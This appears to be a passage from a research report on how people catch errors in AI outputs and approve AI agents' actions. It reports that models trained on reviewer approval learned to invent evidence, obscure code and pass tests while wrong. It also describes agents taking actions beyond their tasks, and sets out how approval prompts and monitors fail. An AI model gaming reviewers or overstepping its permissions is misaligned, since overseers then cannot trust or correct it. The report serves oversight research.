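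The outcome is worse when the model can't produce the right answer at all, because approval can then only favor some wrong answers over others. With the same numbers, subtle errors make up half of the answers at the start, 80% after one round and 94% after two. Reviewers approve more answers each round, though all of them are still wrong. This may be why approval rose in the Wen experiment while accuracy did not. The researchers saw the model learn to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read.

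Hosking and colleagues had found early hints of the same process. Raters' overall marks correlated strongly with how assertive an answer was (0.68). Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers received similar marks. That comparison is weak evidence about training, because the models differed in many other ways. But if reviewers approve assertive answers more readily, training on their approval should make models more assertive. Assertiveness also made factual errors harder for raters to notice.

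Splitting the judgement into questions makes some subtle errors easier to see, which lowers the 80% in the example, but training still rewards outputs whose errors reviewers miss. Suppose a developer trains a model on reviewers' answers to three questions about every company summary: whether the emissions figure matches the table, whether the year is right, and whether each claim has a citation. The model will probably get better at figures and years. But it gets no reward for describing the company's climate target correctly, so errors there can remain or increase. It may also learn to add a citation to every claim, whether or not the cited page supports it.

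Software tests are also a fixed list of specific questions, each about what the program returns for a given input. In the Wen experiment, the model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong. A developer can make such a list harder to exploit by changing the questions between rounds, or by keeping some out of training and using them only to check whether the model has really improved.

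Fill-in questions might resist this kind of training better, but none of these experiments tested them. The experiments mostly changed how finely raters divided the output or what list they worked from, and raters still read the AI's text and marked it right or wrong. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 earlier papers on long summaries and found only 2 that had people evaluate the summaries through questions and answers.

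If reviewers looked up a figure in the source without seeing the output, its confident tone could not sway them, and a program would reward the model only when the model's figure matched theirs. The program would still reward a wrong figure whenever the reviewer made the same mistake, so training could favour errors that reviewers tend to make, such as copying the figure from the next column.

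## What helps people catch errors in AI suggestions?

A reviewer usually starts with the AI's answer already on the screen. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and it can be strong. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates from AI-written CVs. Their choices showed little bias without AI suggestions, but they followed the recommendations of a simulated, severely biased AI system about 90% of the time. Hiring choices have no answer key, so the experiment shows how far people follow a machine but not how many errors they miss.

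### When only "no" takes extra work

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues does have an answer key. It varied three things: whether participants had to type a correction after answering "incorrect", whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether participants could win a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus, open to half of the participants, was £0.75 on top of £1.95 for the task. The researchers randomly assigned people to the eight resulting groups. Everyone saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. The AI's figure was wrong for four of those and right for three.

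The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small and most people could not expect to win it. An early run of three errors also did not make participants more careful with the later tables. Anyone who had missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

Only the typing requirement made a difference, leading to more false approvals and fewer false alarms. The 2025 preprint reported a small gain in accuracy, but Beck and colleagues dropped it from the abstract when they published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, so the rise in false approvals is the result to rely on.

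Accuracy is a poor guide here anyway, because it depends on how many of the figures are wrong. In this experiment,

accuracy = [4 × (1 − false approval rate) + 3 × (1 − false alarm rate)] ÷ 7

Suppose a new prompt raises the false approval rate by 10 percentage points and lowers the false alarm rate by 5. With the experiment's mix of tables, accuracy falls by almost 4 points. In a workplace where only 5% of the AI's figures are wrong, the same change raises accuracy by about 4 points, even though reviewers approve more of the wrong ones.

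A week before the task, 1,230 of the study's participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The sceptics accepted fewer wrong figures than the enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so suspicion improved accuracy. If an AI system were nearly always right, the same sceptics might still catch more errors than their colleagues but be less accurate overall. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey behaved much like those who favoured AI, so an organisation that recruits reviewers in the usual way should probably expect them to trust AI somewhat too much.

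Having to type a number may have deterred participants who suspected that the AI's figure was wrong but hadn't worked out the right one. A participant who had already read 533 in the table could type it in a second or two, but someone with only a suspicion had more work to do and could avoid it by clicking "correct". This would explain why false alarms fell too, since people who object on a hunch are often mistaken. The explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not separate hunches from firm objections.

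When reviewers have to fill in a figure only if they reject the AI's, approving takes less effort. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags. A designer could also ask every reviewer for the figure, whether or not they accept the AI's. None of the eight groups worked that way, and all of them saw the AI's figure, so the experiment does not compare fill-in questions with endorsement prompts. Studies of blank audit forms and preloaded survey answers come closer to that comparison.

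Balancing the effort would not have helped much with the hardest tables, where participants had to understand the definitions. In a table from BlackBerry, the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required understanding the two standard ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, one based on the local grid's average emissions and the other on the company's electricity contracts. 79% of participants wrongly rejected the figure. Misunderstanding the definitions led people to reject correct figures as well as accept wrong ones.

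### Answering before the AI does

A designer can also make reviewers start on the problem before the AI's suggestion appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both answers, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

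Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick acceptance:

- **Answer first.** Workers gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.
- **Wait.** Workers saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **On demand.** Workers saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

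The table shows how workers did on the first step, finding the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut false approvals by 16 percentage points but did not improve overall accuracy, so workers using them must have made slightly less use of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, these workers found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for workers who saw the suggestion at once. That is a small loss if errors have serious consequences.

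Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result for workers who answered first was probably close to the 27% average. If about half of them were right before they saw the suggestion, as workers without AI were, many must have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. A review system could limit this by keeping the first answer and having someone else check any mismatch. In the Jelmoli example, a reviewer who typed 533 before seeing the summary would expose the error, even if they later found 869 more convincing.

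Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for the simpler ones. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People dealt best with wrong suggestions when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that lets its reviewers choose a design may end up with the one with which they miss the most errors.

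Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and by nearly as much, from 9% to 26%, among people low in it. But the share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and only from 3% to 6% among people low in it. Forcing people to pause seems to have helped both groups notice the mistake, but it did less to help people low in the trait work out what to do instead.

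The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because those people mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. The results therefore describe workers who made some effort. Someone who wants to do as little as possible can sit through a 30-second wait without thinking about the meal, or pick a random answer before copying the AI's.

### Explanations put as questions

An AI's explanations can make its wrong suggestions more persuasive, even though they are often provided to help reviewers notice bad reasoning. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with questions by having 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an explanation from the AI, and some got the same kind of information as a question.

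Suppose a reader sees the claim that electric cars cause asthma because both have become more common. An explanation of the error would be that two things can rise together without one causing the other. If the reader is instead asked, "If two things rise together, does it follow that one causes the other?", they have to finish the argument themselves.

People who saw questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no help. According to an MIT Media Lab page about the project, the questions also made people more inclined to check other sources. That may be the more useful effect for a reviewer, who can't work out the right figure for the Jelmoli summary without the table.

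In this experiment, however, the AI's questions always pointed to real flaws, and people who followed the hints did well. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong and its question leads the reader towards a false conclusion. A system that can identify the wrong sentence in its own output could also correct it, so in practice the questions would have to come from another system or a person.

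Experienced professionals may find such questions less useful. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a tool that predicts how well different back pain treatments will work and displays questions beside its predictions. The specialists said the questions would not help them much, because they already considered some of the factors the questions raised and thought others unimportant. They saw some value in the questions as reminders, for instance at the end of a long day, and as a way to stop less experienced colleagues from simply following the prediction.

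The tool included two kinds of questions, which designers should distinguish. "Does the prediction change your initial judgement?" is meant to prompt reflection, but a tired doctor can answer it with a quick "no". To answer the fill-in question "When was the specified surgery performed and at which location of the spine?", the doctor has to know the patient's history or look it up. The tool takes earlier operations into account, but one from 20 years ago may have little bearing on the case, so asking for the date can expose a specific weakness in the prediction.

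The specialists thought that good questions should be answerable, lead to some action and cover things doctors don't already consider, without demanding too much. These opinions came from interviews, and Fischer and colleagues did not measure whether the questions helped anyone catch a wrong prediction. They also tried having a language model write the questions. A few of these referred to measurements that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels, so a conscientious reviewer would look for them and find nothing.

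### Marking likely errors

Highlighting shows reviewers where to look without using questions. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, where Chakraborty was chief responsible AI officer. In the experiment, 140 of the firm's research staff had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using text from ChatGPT. One group's text had highlights for correct passages, possible errors and omissions. Another group's had highlights only for possible errors and omissions, and a third group's had none.

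The group with all three kinds of highlight caught more errors and omissions than the group with none, but took longer. Chakraborty thinks that marking only errors and omissions struck the best balance. He gives no figures for errors or time, so readers can't tell whether the extra time was worth it. The missing figures matter more because his article is a commentary from a company that sponsors the outlet.

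The highlighting tool was hypothetical, and a real one would miss some errors. Suppose a document has ten errors and a reviewer normally catches four. A tool marks six of them, and the reviewer then catches 80% of the marked errors, or about five. If the reviewer relaxes about the unmarked text and catches only one of the other four errors, the total still rises from four to about six. But the errors that remain are now mostly ones that the tool can't detect, and the reviewer was the only safeguard against those. (These numbers are invented.)

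In a survey, all three groups gave similar answers about whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. This suggests that the highlights helped people with the text they were reading but didn't teach them to find errors in the next one. Chakraborty concludes that the participants overestimated their ability, but similar answers don't show that.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

An AI system can also do some of the checking for the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Because these steps are separate, the researchers could show raters some of them and hide the rest.

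The raters were online workers who judged sentences from an AI system's answers. The researchers already had reliable labels for 1,918 such sentences. On the full set, the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3%. Human help is most valuable on these sentences, where the checker's verdict is most likely to mislead.

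Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different kinds of help and a tenth group none. The table shows how often individual raters in three of these groups were right about the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the checker's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

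Seeing the checker's full output raised raters' accuracy the most when the checker was right and lowered it the most when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly improved. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the checker was right, but its mistakes did not lower their accuracy. Showing the evidence alone was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Hiding the verdict seems to have made raters finish the check themselves, much as a fill-in question does.

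Search results without selected quotations made no difference, perhaps because raters ignored them. Showing raters two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, neither misled them when the checker was wrong nor helped them when it was right. They may have ignored these outputs too, since there was twice as much to read as with any other kind of help.

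Evidence can still mislead if the AI chooses it badly. For the Jelmoli summary, the reviewer can see that 869 belongs to 2019 if the system shows the whole Scope 3 row with its years, but not if it shows only the cell containing 869. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy, which combines false approvals with false alarms, so a rise of four points could come from fewer of either.

In a later round, evidence no longer improved the raters' judgements of the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made those judgements significantly worse. Many of the raters had more practice by then, and their accuracy on the full set without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Help that suits new reviewers may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

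The study's best overall result was 91.3% accuracy, reached when the AI checker handled the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of raters with evidence decided the rest. The same arrangement with unaided raters reached 89.3%, and the checker alone reached 87.7%. Practice may also explain part of the best result, because the raters with evidence worked later than the unaided ones and some had taken part before. Raters with evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour, so this kind of review makes sense only for a small share of outputs.

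### When the AI fills in the answers

A larger study that Jain also led found that assistance can make reviewers look more accurate while they catch fewer errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. They compared unaided answers with answers given with two kinds of help. Some raters saw up to three possible answers from the model Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. In the other kind, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater.

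| Majority answer of three raters | Three possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions, without help → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Right when the model was wrong, without help → with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes with either kind of help. The smaller questions still slightly improved overall accuracy because raters agreed with the model more often when it was right. The share of detailed plans for unsafe actions that raters wrongly judged safe rose from about 10% to 19% with the three answers and to 15% with the smaller questions. Raters also made fewer mistakes about safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans.

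These comparisons do not prove that the help caused the change, because the study did not separate its effect from other differences between the conditions. The researchers also classed the model as right or wrong by its separate answer to each question, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the model could search the web when answering on its own but not when helping raters. This may partly explain why the three-answer method cut accuracy by 26 points on one of those sets.

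The results for the three possible answers show a risk in offering reviewers a choice. When the model's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one in a set of questions about deception, and 16% in a set about values. Picking at random would have done better, as there were never more than three options. Raters did not know which answer the model favoured, and the options appeared in random order, so they cannot have been deferring to its ranking. More likely, the wrong answer that the model favoured was also the one people found most convincing. A choice between 869 and 533 tonnes should work better as long as the reviewer opens the table, because a justification can't change what the table shows.

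Splitting the question into smaller ones could have tested whether people catch more errors when they supply facts themselves, but in effect it mostly asked raters to endorse the model's answers. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had nothing left to fill in. Raters could edit the answers, but they could also accept them all without typing a word.

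## What happens when people approve the actions of AI agents?

An AI agent requests approval before it acts, so the reviewer has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet. Someone can later correct a wrong figure in a summary, but an approved command may delete a file for good. The reviewer is usually also the agent's user, who mainly wants to finish the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this double role is one reason people stop paying attention to what they approve.

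### What the prompt shows

In its original default mode, Claude Code requests approval for every file change and every shell command (a text instruction that the computer runs), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed permission systems and found that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command. Some general-purpose assistants ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Agents sometimes show more, such as a preview of file changes or an outline of a whole plan, but rarely when they request approval for a single command.

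*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reproduces a permission prompt from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and then searches the file for the old and new words. The script is harmless, but the user has to read a small program to find that out. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains.

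A more specific question doesn't solve this problem by itself. A user who sees only `python3 setup.py` can't say which files it will change without opening the script.

Users nevertheless approve nearly every action. The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier dates from August 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%. Users are much more critical of plans. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to read than a command, but people can also reject one because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many errors they catch.

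### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. In the model of checking, it lowers *c*, the chance that the reviewer checks at all.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study changed the approval prompt for an ordinary command to show a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

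Fatigue can explain only part of this, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. Some may have already had a habit of approving prompts from their everyday work. The decline may also be partly due to testers who don't read the prompts, since they get through more of them and are more likely to reach 50.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of requests, so catching 5% of the harmful commands late in a session may be little better than refusing at random. But the testers had no projects of their own at risk, and developers protecting their own code would probably do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a result that made human review look bad, because it was promoting an automatic classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands.

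Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants said they considered the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve actions only because they are tired of the requests.

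To study how people's review of agents fails outside experiments, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most described real damage or a working attack, while 83 described a weakness not yet shown to have caused harm. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. At least six involved both.

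These numbers don't show how often approval fails, because people report lost files more readily than accidents that a prompt prevented. In the 80 reports where users had turned the prompts off, different wording would have helped only if it had persuaded them to leave the prompts on. A prompt that demands more work could lead more users to turn prompts off.

### The same requests on four screens

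If prompts leave out information people need, adding it should reduce false approvals. Hossain and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 study with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about unsafe requests.

In one scenario, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which contains the raw invoice rows. Because the recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, nobody can tell from the request alone that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

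The four screens gave different amounts of help:

- **Conventional prompt.** A short description of the action.
- **Exact action.** The precise details of the action as well, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Chronological log.** The user's original instructions and a full record of what the agent had done, in order.
- **Consequence screen.** The same facts as the log, but with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated above the buttons. In the invoice scenario, it says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. It doesn't say that this breaks the rule.

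| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

False approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence screen, a total drop of almost 31 points. The second difference is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced false approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence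 screen than with the log, probably because they didn't have to work out which events mattered.

The better screens made people more cautious and also better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Across all participants, sensitivity rose from about 1.26 with the conventional prompt to 1.77 with the consequence screen. Greater caution alone would have raised false alarms to about 29%, but they rose only to 14%.

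All four screens asked people to approve or deny the request, so the improvement came from better evidence. This matters for any claim that specific questions help reviewers, because a designer who asks a specific question often supplies the evidence for it too. Suppose a company replaces "Approve sending report.csv?" with "What data does report.csv contain?" and adds a link to the agent's log. If false approvals fall, the log may be the reason. To find out, the company would have to show some reviewers the log with the old question.

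People still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when they saw the consequence screen. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they did no better with that screen than with the log, approving 7 of 30 such requests on each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. All the statements of consequences in the study were also correct, so the results don't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Automation bias could lead them to accept it.

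Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than most users encounter. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the same rates applied, people would approve between five and six of the unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and two or three with the consequence screen. With the consequence screen, people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests, or roughly 19 for each additional unsafe one they refused. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would take them almost five hours longer, if the median times are treated as averages. People who rarely encounter an unsafe request might also read less carefully, which could make the rates worse.

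### Rules written in advance

Another way to improve approval is to have people make some decisions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions. Its tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

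One group of participants decided on every action. In the second group, a language model let eight actions through and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for the participant to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

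Overreaching actions went ahead most often in the group that wrote rules for the agent. The agent carried out 148 of the 245 it attempted in that group, or 60%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The rule-writing participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 148 actions at a prompt, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

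The table shows how often people approved some of these actions when a prompt appeared.

| Overreaching action | Decided on everything | Model screened actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
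| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The percentages for the people who wrote rules are slightly misleading, because those who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, so they aren't counted as refusing. But the 60% figure for overreaching actions that went ahead covers everyone in the group. Yan also added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

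Approval fatigue doesn't explain the difference, because people who wrote rules approved overreaching actions more often even though they answered fewer prompts (about 11 on average, compared with 18 in the group that decided on everything). Having written a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, since Yan did not ask people why they approved. The groups did not reliably differ in how much control they felt they had, so people's confidence in a permission system is a poor guide to how well it protects them.

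Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, so unreadable commands can't be the explanation either. People could tell from the prompt what the agent was trying to do, but they had to remember whether their task called for it. A fill-in question such as "Which of your instructions does this carry out?" might make them compare the action with their task, though Yan did not test one.

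Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, but someone might welcome such an action, such as a phone call to confirm a flight. Approving the invoice request in the Hossain study was more clearly a mistake, because the request broke an explicit instruction.

### Typing the key fact before saying yes

Computer security researchers have tested prompts that make people engage with a particular fact before they can continue. For *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues recruited online workers to review games on three websites. They secretly ran the third site, which displayed what looked like a warning from the worker's own computer.

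In one experiment, people decided whether to install software after seeing a warning that named its publisher. Some saw the real publisher, Microsoft, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". In another, the warning showed a game's request for either a harmless permission to store a website cookie or access to all files on the computer. One version of each warning made people retype the publisher or permission before they could say yes. They couldn't paste it, but they could refuse without typing anything.

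| What people accepted | Ordinary warning | Retyping required |
|---|---|---|
| Software from "Miicr0s0ft" | 53 of 87 (61%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |
| Software from Microsoft | 64 of 101 (63%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| Access to all files | 41 of 81 (51%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| A website cookie | 47 of 82 (57%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

With the ordinary warning, people were almost as likely to install the suspicious software as the genuine software. Having to retype the publisher's name roughly halved suspicious installations and hardly affected genuine ones. In the permissions experiment, retyping also deterred many people from granting the harmless request, perhaps because the typing was tedious. The groups that had to type were small in that experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

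A reviewer can supply a fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Retyping the publisher's name made people read it, but some installed the software anyway. Of the 31 people who typed "Miicr0s0ft" and went ahead with the installation, 23 could later pick out that publisher from a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

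Other designs worked nearly as well as retyping. When an animation highlighted the publisher and people had to wait five seconds, 30 of 96 installed the suspicious software, about the same share as with retyping. But 14 people in the waiting group installed it and couldn't identify the publisher afterwards, compared with 8 in the retyping group. Retyping was the slowest option, so waiting may be better for decisions where a mistake is less serious.

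### Does the effect survive repetition?

A user who approves hundreds of commands a day could learn to retype a name as mechanically as they click "yes". In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same prompt as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, the only available answer was "yes", and the highlighted field showed how many prompts they had answered. After about two and a half minutes, the field changed to a message that they could finish early by pressing "no".

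About 73% of people who had to retype the field responded the first time the message changed, compared with 14% of people who saw the ordinary prompt. Bright colours alone did no better, at 15%, though they had seemed to help people who saw the installation warning only once. Designs that seem to work in a short test can therefore fail once people get used to them.

This experiment couldn't show whether repetition had weakened the effect of retyping, because everyone had seen many prompts before the change. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who had seen few prompts. With an ordinary prompt, repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third, but it did not reduce the share with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

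That is encouraging, but the 2013 experiment lasted only five minutes, and its prompts had nothing to do with security. Months of use might give different results. Participants also had no way to turn the prompts off, whereas people who find the typing annoying in everyday use could do so, as many users of coding agents already do.

Retyping is weaker than a true fill-in question because the answer is already on the screen. People have to read the field, but they don't have to compare it with anything else. In the invoice scenario, a user who has to type "report.csv" learns nothing about what the file contains. Typing "raw invoice rows" might remind them that the auditor was supposed to receive only totals, but the system can require those words only if it has traced where the data came from.

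### Has anyone tested this with AI agents?

No published experiment appears to have made people type the key fact or answer a question about it before they approve an AI agent's action. Anthropic's test and the studies by Hossain and Yan all recorded whether people approved or refused, and none compared different questions. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents.

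An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the question from the effect of the evidence. Two groups would see the conventional prompt with a link to the agent's log, and two would see the consequence screen. In each pair, one group would click "Approve" or "Deny", while the other would first have to state what data the agent was about to send. If the question helped only people with the conventional prompt, its main benefit would probably be that it made them open the log. If it also helped people who saw the consequence screen, stating the answer would have some value beyond seeing the evidence.

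## When does an overall judgement work better than specific questions?

Suppose the Jelmoli summary also misstates the year by which the company plans to halve its emissions. A reviewer who looks up the 2020 figure in the table will catch the error in that figure, but may never read the sentence about the target. A reviewer who has to judge the whole page might read that sentence and notice that the year looks odd.

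Specific questions catch only the errors that their writer thought to ask about. An expert asked for an overall judgement may also notice a problem that no list of questions would cover, such as a paragraph in which every sentence is true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, raises a similar objection to the common university practice of marking students' work against criteria announced in advance. In a keynote talk, Sadler argues that preset criteria often lead to unsound judgements, and contrasts this approach with judging the whole piece first and then giving reasons for the judgement. A marker may discover what matters most about an essay only while reading it, after the criteria have been fixed.

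### How much the questions have to cover

Some algebra shows how serious this limit is. Let *q* be the share of errors that fall under the questions, and *a* the chance that a reviewer finds such an error. Let *u* be the chance that the reviewer notices any other error while answering, and *h* the chance that an overall review finds an error of either kind. Specific questions then find more errors than an overall review when

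*qa* + (1 − *q*)*u* > *h*

If *a* is larger than *u*, this means that *q* has to exceed

break-even coverage = (*h* − *u*) ÷ (*a* − *u*)

Suppose reviewers answering specific questions find 80% of the errors the questions cover (*a* = 0.8) and 10% of the others (*u* = 0.1), while reviewers making an overall judgement find 50% of all errors (*h* = 0.5). The break-even point, where both groups find the same number of errors, is then about 57% coverage. If there are 100 errors and the questions cover 70, reviewers answering them find 56 of those and 3 of the other 30, for a total of 59, compared with 50 for reviewers making an overall judgement. If the questions cover only 40, the total falls to 38. These values are illustrative, and the break-even point changes considerably when one of them changes.

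| What changes | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| An overall review finds 30% of errors instead of 50% | 29% |
| An overall review finds 70% | 86% |
| Reviewers notice 30% of the errors outside the questions instead of 10% | 40% |
| Reviewers find 60% of the errors under the questions instead of 80% | 80% |

The coverage objection is therefore strongest where people already review well. In Anthropic's experiment, about 13% of testers refused the dangerous command. If reviewers asked for endorsement catch errors at that rate, the break-even coverage falls to about 4%, and almost any sensible question is an improvement. A specialist who reads every line and finds 70% of the errors should switch to specific questions only if the list is very complete.

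The formula weights every error equally and leaves out false alarms. A list can cover nine errors in ten and still miss the one that would harm somebody, so an organisation may prefer to measure *q* as a share of expected harm.

Coverage can also shrink while the questions stay the same. Suppose the questions cover 70 out of 100 errors, and the developer of the AI system fixes half of those 70. The questions now cover 35 of the remaining 65 errors, or 54%, which is below the break-even. Reviewers who answer them would find about 31 errors, while an overall review would find 32 or 33.

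### What people miss while looking for something else

The least familiar quantity in the formula is *u*, the chance of noticing an error nobody asked about. Psychologists study a closely related effect called *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on a task.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 articles on the subject. In the best known, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five sets of CT images. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

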